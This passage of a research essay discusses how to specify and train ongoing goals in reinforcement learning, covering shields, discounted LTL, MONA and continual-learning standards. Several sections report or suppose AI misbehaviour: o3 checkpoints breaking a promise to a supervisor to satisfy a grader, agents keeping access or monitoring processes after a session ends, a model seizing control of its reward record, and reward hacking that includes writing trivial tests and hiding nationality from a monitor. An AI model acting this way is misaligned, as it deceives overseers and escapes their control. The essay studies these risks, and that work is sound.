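Another goal that can earn the same score as the intended one is to satisfy the grader, the program that scores the model's output. A model with this goal behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two goals apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while the company's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set showed a model acting on this information.

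They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
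| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar trend appeared when the disagreement was over harmless coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, leadership or the law, while their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tests, including one with more realistic programming exercises. These results come from one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks.

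One possible explanation is that satisfying the grader is useful in almost any training task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose 1,000 training runs are spread evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be useful in at most ten runs, while working out what the grader rewards can be useful in all 1,000. If every run used that one environment, the trick could be useful in all 1,000 too.

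*Physics of RL* explores the same hypothesis in a toy model, where enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Neither line of work measures whether a model has goals that extend past the episode. One model might pursue only a high score in the current episode, while another might pursue a high score so that its trainers leave its long-term goal alone. Both would side with the grader in the tests on o3, and Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't distinguish between them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also warns against treating reward-seeking as a single motive, because similar motives are at least about as plausible as a desire for reward on the current episode and carry different risks.

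The prediction about varied training also leaves the question open. Varying the length of tasks counts against a goal with one particular time limit, but it doesn't distinguish between a goal with a flexible limit and one with no limit. For example, if training tasks last anywhere from five minutes to six hours, "finish within five minutes" does badly on many of them, while "finish before the limit, whatever it is" and "get the task done" can both do well on all of them.

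### Errors in both directions

An agent meant to have an ongoing goal may learn one that ends with the episode. For example, an agent trained to defend a network in 500-step runs might learn to avoid losing points before the run ends, rather than to keep the network safe. In deployment there is no step 500, so its behavior depends on what it treats as the end. If it treats each working shift as a run, it may leave an intruder in place shortly before every handover, and the next shift will suffer the damage. The tests on longer tasks in the previous section might not reveal this, because they measure whether an agent's skill lasts, not whether it values what happens after the test.

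A model can also learn a longer-term goal than its owner wants. A model trained to fix one fault per session might learn to want the system free of faults, and leave a monitoring process running or keep its access after the session ends. Even a goal that refers only to the current score can have this effect. Carlsmith describes a model that wants the number recorded as its reward never to be changed. Protecting that database entry has no end point, even if the episode lasts only ten minutes, so the model would have a reason to gain and keep control over the database. Carlsmith advises caution about editing rewards after an episode, because this can make the real episode longer than the trainer intended. Anyone who deliberately trains a model to be short-sighted faces the same risk.

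The two-copy method could be adapted to look for such goals, since Højmark and colleagues expect it to work for other dispositions as well. One copy would read that the system deletes all work when the session ends, and the other that users keep the work for years. Both would read that the grader scores only the session itself. Each copy would then choose between a higher score now and an improvement that helps only later. If the second copy gave up more of its score, its behaviour would depend on what happens after the episode, but it might have no long-term goal of its own and be serving users who want lasting work. If both copies behaved the same, it could be that neither takes account of what happens after the session, or that the model has a long-term goal and is protecting it by scoring well.

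## Other ways to state an ongoing goal

Many of the difficulties so far come from taking "forever" literally. No server runs forever, and the usual reason for judging its defender on an infinite run is that such a run stands for one whose end date nobody knows. An owner who knew that the server would retire after 500,000 steps could train for exactly that length. Without a date, the owner wants one policy that does well whenever the run ends. For example, a 69-step migration comes out ahead in every run of at least 139 steps, so the owner can approve it without knowing the date.

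The reply is weaker when an infinite run would turn out differently from any plausible lifetime. Suppose an update tool destroys the server once in a trillion steps, which at one decision a minute is about once in 1.9 million years. Under the goal "the server is always up", this tool has a value of 0, the same as a tool that will destroy the server tomorrow. No owner would value the two tools equally, which is a good reason to look for other ways to state the goal.

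### A finite goal that renews itself

An agent could aim to stay safe for the next 1,000 steps and adopt the same goal again at every step. Because 1,000 steps always remain, it never reaches a last step at which it could benefit from neglecting safety. Each goal is also learnable under Yang and colleagues' theorem, since a fixed number of steps determines whether the agent has met it.

Some shields (filters that block an agent's riskier actions) work this way. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the designer chooses a window of $h$ steps and a risk limit $\theta$. The shield allows an action only if some way of continuing would keep the agent safe throughout the window with probability at least $1-\theta$. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but the shield estimates their probabilities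 from the agent's experience. If the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

The main objection is that small risks add up. If the server has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in each period of 1,000 steps, it survives 1,000 periods with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. At one step a minute, 1,000 periods take less than two years.

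| Risk per period | Survival after 100 periods | After 1,000 periods | After 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The owner can match the risk limit to the service's planned lifetime. Any constant risk above zero is too high for an unlimited number of periods, but zero risk may be impossible to achieve. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore compare each action with the safest one available. At a setting of 0.5, for example, their shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest possible risk.

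Checking the goal again at every step can give much less protection than the table suggests. Suppose the agent can choose between a harmless update tool and a faulty one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the server with each use. If the shield of Brorholt and colleagues limits the risk to 0.1 per cent over a 1,000-step window, it allows the faulty tool, because the agent could use the harmless one for the rest of the window. The same reasoning allows the faulty tool at every later step. If the agent uses it every time, the server has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores risks already taken, and that ignoring them keeps the computation manageable.

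A short window can also miss slow problems. If a disk fills up in 5,000 steps and a replacement takes 2,000 steps to arrive, a 1,000-step window gives no reason to order one until it is too late. The window has to be longer than the slowest recovery, so the designer needs much the same knowledge to set it as to choose a discount factor.

A stricter approach requires every window in the run to be good. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) studies goals of this kind, in which the average reward, counted from any step, must reach a target within a fixed number of steps. If the target is 99 per cent uptime and the limit is 1,000 steps, no outage can last longer than ten steps. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that such goals are stricter than the ordinary long-run average, which allows outages of any length if they are rare enough.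 But requiring every window to be good is itself an "always" goal, so it brings back the problem of learning from a limited number of samples.

### Logic in which late violations count less

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) introduces geometric LTL, the version of LTL whose operators can expire at any step. It was designed to describe tasks in a way that keeps the same meaning across environments, which ordinary rewards often fail to do.

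Suppose an agent has to move data to a new site without any leak. Route 1 is certain to leak for one step and then arrives. Route 2 has a probability $p$ of getting stuck in a state that leaks forever, and otherwise arrives without a leak. Only route 2 can succeed, so it is the better choice for every $p$ below 1. Now give the agent 1 point for arriving and a penalty for each step with a leak, with $\gamma=0.8$. At $p=0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 ranks the routes correctly. At $p=0.3$, no penalty works, because a permanent leak counts as five leaking steps after discounting, so route 2 averages 1.5 leaking steps and route 1 has only one. Geometric LTL ranks the routes correctly in both cases because it tracks whether a leak has occurred and ignores later ones.

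*Discounting in LTL* (2014) introduced discounted LTL, which gives each run a score between 0 and 1. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which "always safe" scores $1-\lambda^n$ if the first violation comes at step $n$, and 1 if there is none. At $\lambda=0.99$, a run scores 0.10 if the first violation comes at step 10, 0.63 at step 100, and 0.99996 at step 1,000. At this $\lambda$, the score is also the probability that an operator with a 1 per cent chance of expiring per step has expired within $n$ steps, so for a simple goal like this one, discounted LTL agrees with the logic that uses expiring operators.

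Discounted and ordinary LTL can differ when a goal has several parts. Discounted LTL scores "A and B" by the lower of the two scores. For example, "always keep the old set-up, and eventually leave it" is impossible, so every policy scores 0 under ordinary LTL. Under discounted LTL with $\lambda=0.99$, the best policy leaves after 69 steps and scores about 0.5. This partial credit is useful if the owner wants a compromise, but it can hide a mistake in the specification.

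Discounted LTL preserves distinctions that a fixed time limit loses. If a run stops at step 500, "infinitely often" and "eventually always" both mean only that the condition holds at the last step. With discounting, "backups infinitely often" favours frequent backups, while "eventually always stable" favours a long stable stretch that starts early.

Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable. If all operators share one discount factor, a reward machine with an ordinary discounted sum reproduces the score exactly. If their discount factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory. As with geometric LTL, learning is possible because "always" has a weaker meaning than in standard LTL.

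The main objection is to that weaker meaning, since an owner may care as much about a late leak as an early one. Discounting can also favour quick success over likely success, as it did with the repair tool and the search for lost files. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this to runs that stop as soon as they succeed. If every run lasts $H$ steps and the reward comes at the end, every success is worth $\gamma^H$ and the ranking depends only on the probability of success.

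In that example, the tool succeeds with probability 0.9 and a search of 5,000 steps with probability 0.993. Giving the reward at step 5,000 therefore ranks the search above the tool, even at $\gamma=0.99$, although the trainer would have to rescale the reward because discounting shrinks it to about $10^{-22}$. *DeepLTL* (2024) suggests another method, eventual discounting, for tasks where the probability of success matters more than speed. It applies the discount only when a run visits a good state, so waiting does not reduce the return.

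The best reply to the objection is again that nobody knows the end date. A constant chance of expiry describes a service that could close at any moment, and the designer can set that chance to match the service's expected lifetime. For a service expected to last ten years, with one decision a minute, the chance is about 0.00000019 per step. A first leak after one year scores 0.10 and one after ten years scores 0.63, so late leaks still matter. But a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 must consider about 24 million steps instead of 459.

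### An evaluator's foresight in place of a long horizon

A trainer can also leave the planning to an overseer. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues train an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, with no weight on later rewards. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The overseer judges how much each action helps with the future and adds this judgement to the reward. The agent then chooses

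$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. A short-sighted agent would never start a migration, because staying earns 1 point now and migrating earns 0. If the overseer expects the migration to pay off and adds 5 points of approval, the agent starts it. The overseer can care about the distant future as much as the owner does, so no discount factor limits how far ahead a benefit can lie.

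If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, the agent's policy is optimal for the original task. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove both results for sums of rewards. The idea also works for a long-run average if the approval equals the best policy's bias in the next state. Each step's expected reward then equals the best average plus a change in bias, and over a long run these changes cancel out.

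The purpose of MONA is to prevent plans in which several steps together earn a high reward for something nobody wanted. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same feedback for both:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.
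- **Deciding on loans.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
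- **Pushing a block.** An agent on a small grid had to push one block into a hole, at which point a camera would end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

The first two tasks had only two steps and the third had a definite end, so these results provide little evidence about ongoing tasks. But they show that the source of the approval matters. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent then learned to influence those decisions through its summary, and nationality again affected the outcome.

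A model trained with MONA misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, top players at first thought it was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues expect that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. In 2025 they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and they intended it for much more capable ones. MONA also removes only one incentive to act on long-term goals, so the model could still have such goals of its own.

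A compromise is to optimise a few steps ahead and leave the rest to approval, but looking further ahead doesn't always help. In one example from the paper, an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91 points in total, while one that optimises two steps ahead loses 91.

### When approval becomes a goal in itself

The overseer's approval mixes ends with means, because it rewards actions for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an agent that maximises such feedback over the long run in an ongoing task can produce very bad results.

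Their example has three states, which we can think of as a server that is waiting, in maintenance or just upgraded. While waiting, the server earns nothing, and each attempt to enter maintenance succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$. A step in maintenance loses 1 point. The agent can stay in maintenance or finish the upgrade, which earns $M$ points and returns the server to waiting. The best policy always moves on. A full cycle takes $1/\varepsilon+2$ steps on average and earns $M-1$ points, so the long-run average is

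$$\frac{M-1}{1/\varepsilon+2}=\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

For $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is $99/102$, or about 0.97. Now suppose the evaluator, knowing that maintenance leads to upgrades, gives it a reward of $M/20=5$ instead of −1:

| Policy | True average | Average under the evaluator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Keep waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in maintenance | −1 | 5 |

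An agent that maximises the evaluator's reward stays in maintenance forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Any reward for maintenance above 0.99 points has this effect, even though 0.99 points is less than 1 per cent of the reward for an upgrade. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value, the agent averages −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

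Common methods of learning rewards from human choices can cause this mixing. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. If researchers fit a reward function as though people judged only what happened within the clips, the function will reward being in a promising position. In an earlier experiment that Marklund and colleagues cite, an agent trained on a learned reward in the game Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder instead of using it to reach a key.

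A good reply to this objection is that MONA never adds up approval over several steps. Suppose the overseer bases approval for each action on the true long-run value of the next state. In the maintenance example, finishing the upgrade then scores 1.97 points more than staying, so the agent finishes it. It ignores the approval that staying would earn again at the next step. This feedback works with one-step optimisation, but an agent that maximises its long-run average approval might never finish the upgrade.

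Trainers who want long-horizon optimisation can instead reward each action by its advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best action in that state. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the agent can't gain by repeating an intermediate step. In theory this leaves the best policies unchanged. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments on episodic tasks in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

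### Giving up the optimal policy as the standard

All these proposals still compare an agent with a best policy. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong standard for an agent that has to keep learning. If one fixed policy were best, the agent could stop learning once it had found it. But the real world is far more complex than any agent's model of it, so to the agent it will seem to keep changing in unpredictable ways. They propose replacing four foundations of the field:

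| Usual foundation | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| A Markov decision process, often one where the agent can return to earlier states | Any process that produces observations in response to the history so far |
| Training that produces a finished policy | Behaviour that keeps responding to experience |
| Expected total reward | Hindsight rationality |
| Test environments with episodes | Test environments without resets, which still have to be developed |

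Hindsight rationality asks whether the agent would have done better by systematically changing its behaviour in the situations it actually encountered. Let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$, $\sigma$ the agent's rule for choosing policies, and $\varphi$ a change to that rule, such as "always use policy 1". Over $T$ steps, the agent's average regret for not making the change is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{i-t}r_i\,\Big|\,\varphi(\sigma),h_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{i-t}r_i\,\Big|\,\sigma,h_t\Big]\Big).$$

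The first term is the reward the agent would have earned over the next $H$ steps with the change, and the second is the reward it earns without the change. The agent is hindsight rational if the regret tends to zero or below for every change in a chosen set. Suppose an intruder keeps switching between two methods of attack, and each of two defences stops only one of them. Using the same defence every time works only part of the time, so an agent that notices each switch quickly can do better than either fixed policy.

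This standard weights every moment of the agent's life equally, because the discount restarts at each step. But the comparison at each step still gives little weight to distant rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that never makes the 69-step migration has no regret, because migrating has a lower discounted return than staying from every step. Bowling and Elelimy mention the option of setting $\gamma=1$ and letting $H$ determine how far ahead the agent should look. With $H=1{,}000$, migrating would earn about 1,860 points and staying about 1,000, so the agent would regret staying.

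A more serious objection is that the agent's own mistakes determine the situations in which it is judged. Suppose an agent destroys its server on the first day. Every policy then earns nothing, so no change in behaviour would help and the agent's average regret tends to zero. By this standard it is as rational as an agent that keeps its server running perfectly. Bowling and Elelimy accept that regret can't in general rank two agents, because each encounters different situations. They reply that regret is meant to judge whether an agent adapts well to the situations it is in, without assuming that it can return to earlier ones. The alternative is to compare whole lives under different policies, but an agent that lives only once can't observe the lives it didn't lead. The owner of an irreplaceable server would therefore need a separate requirement that the agent not destroy it.
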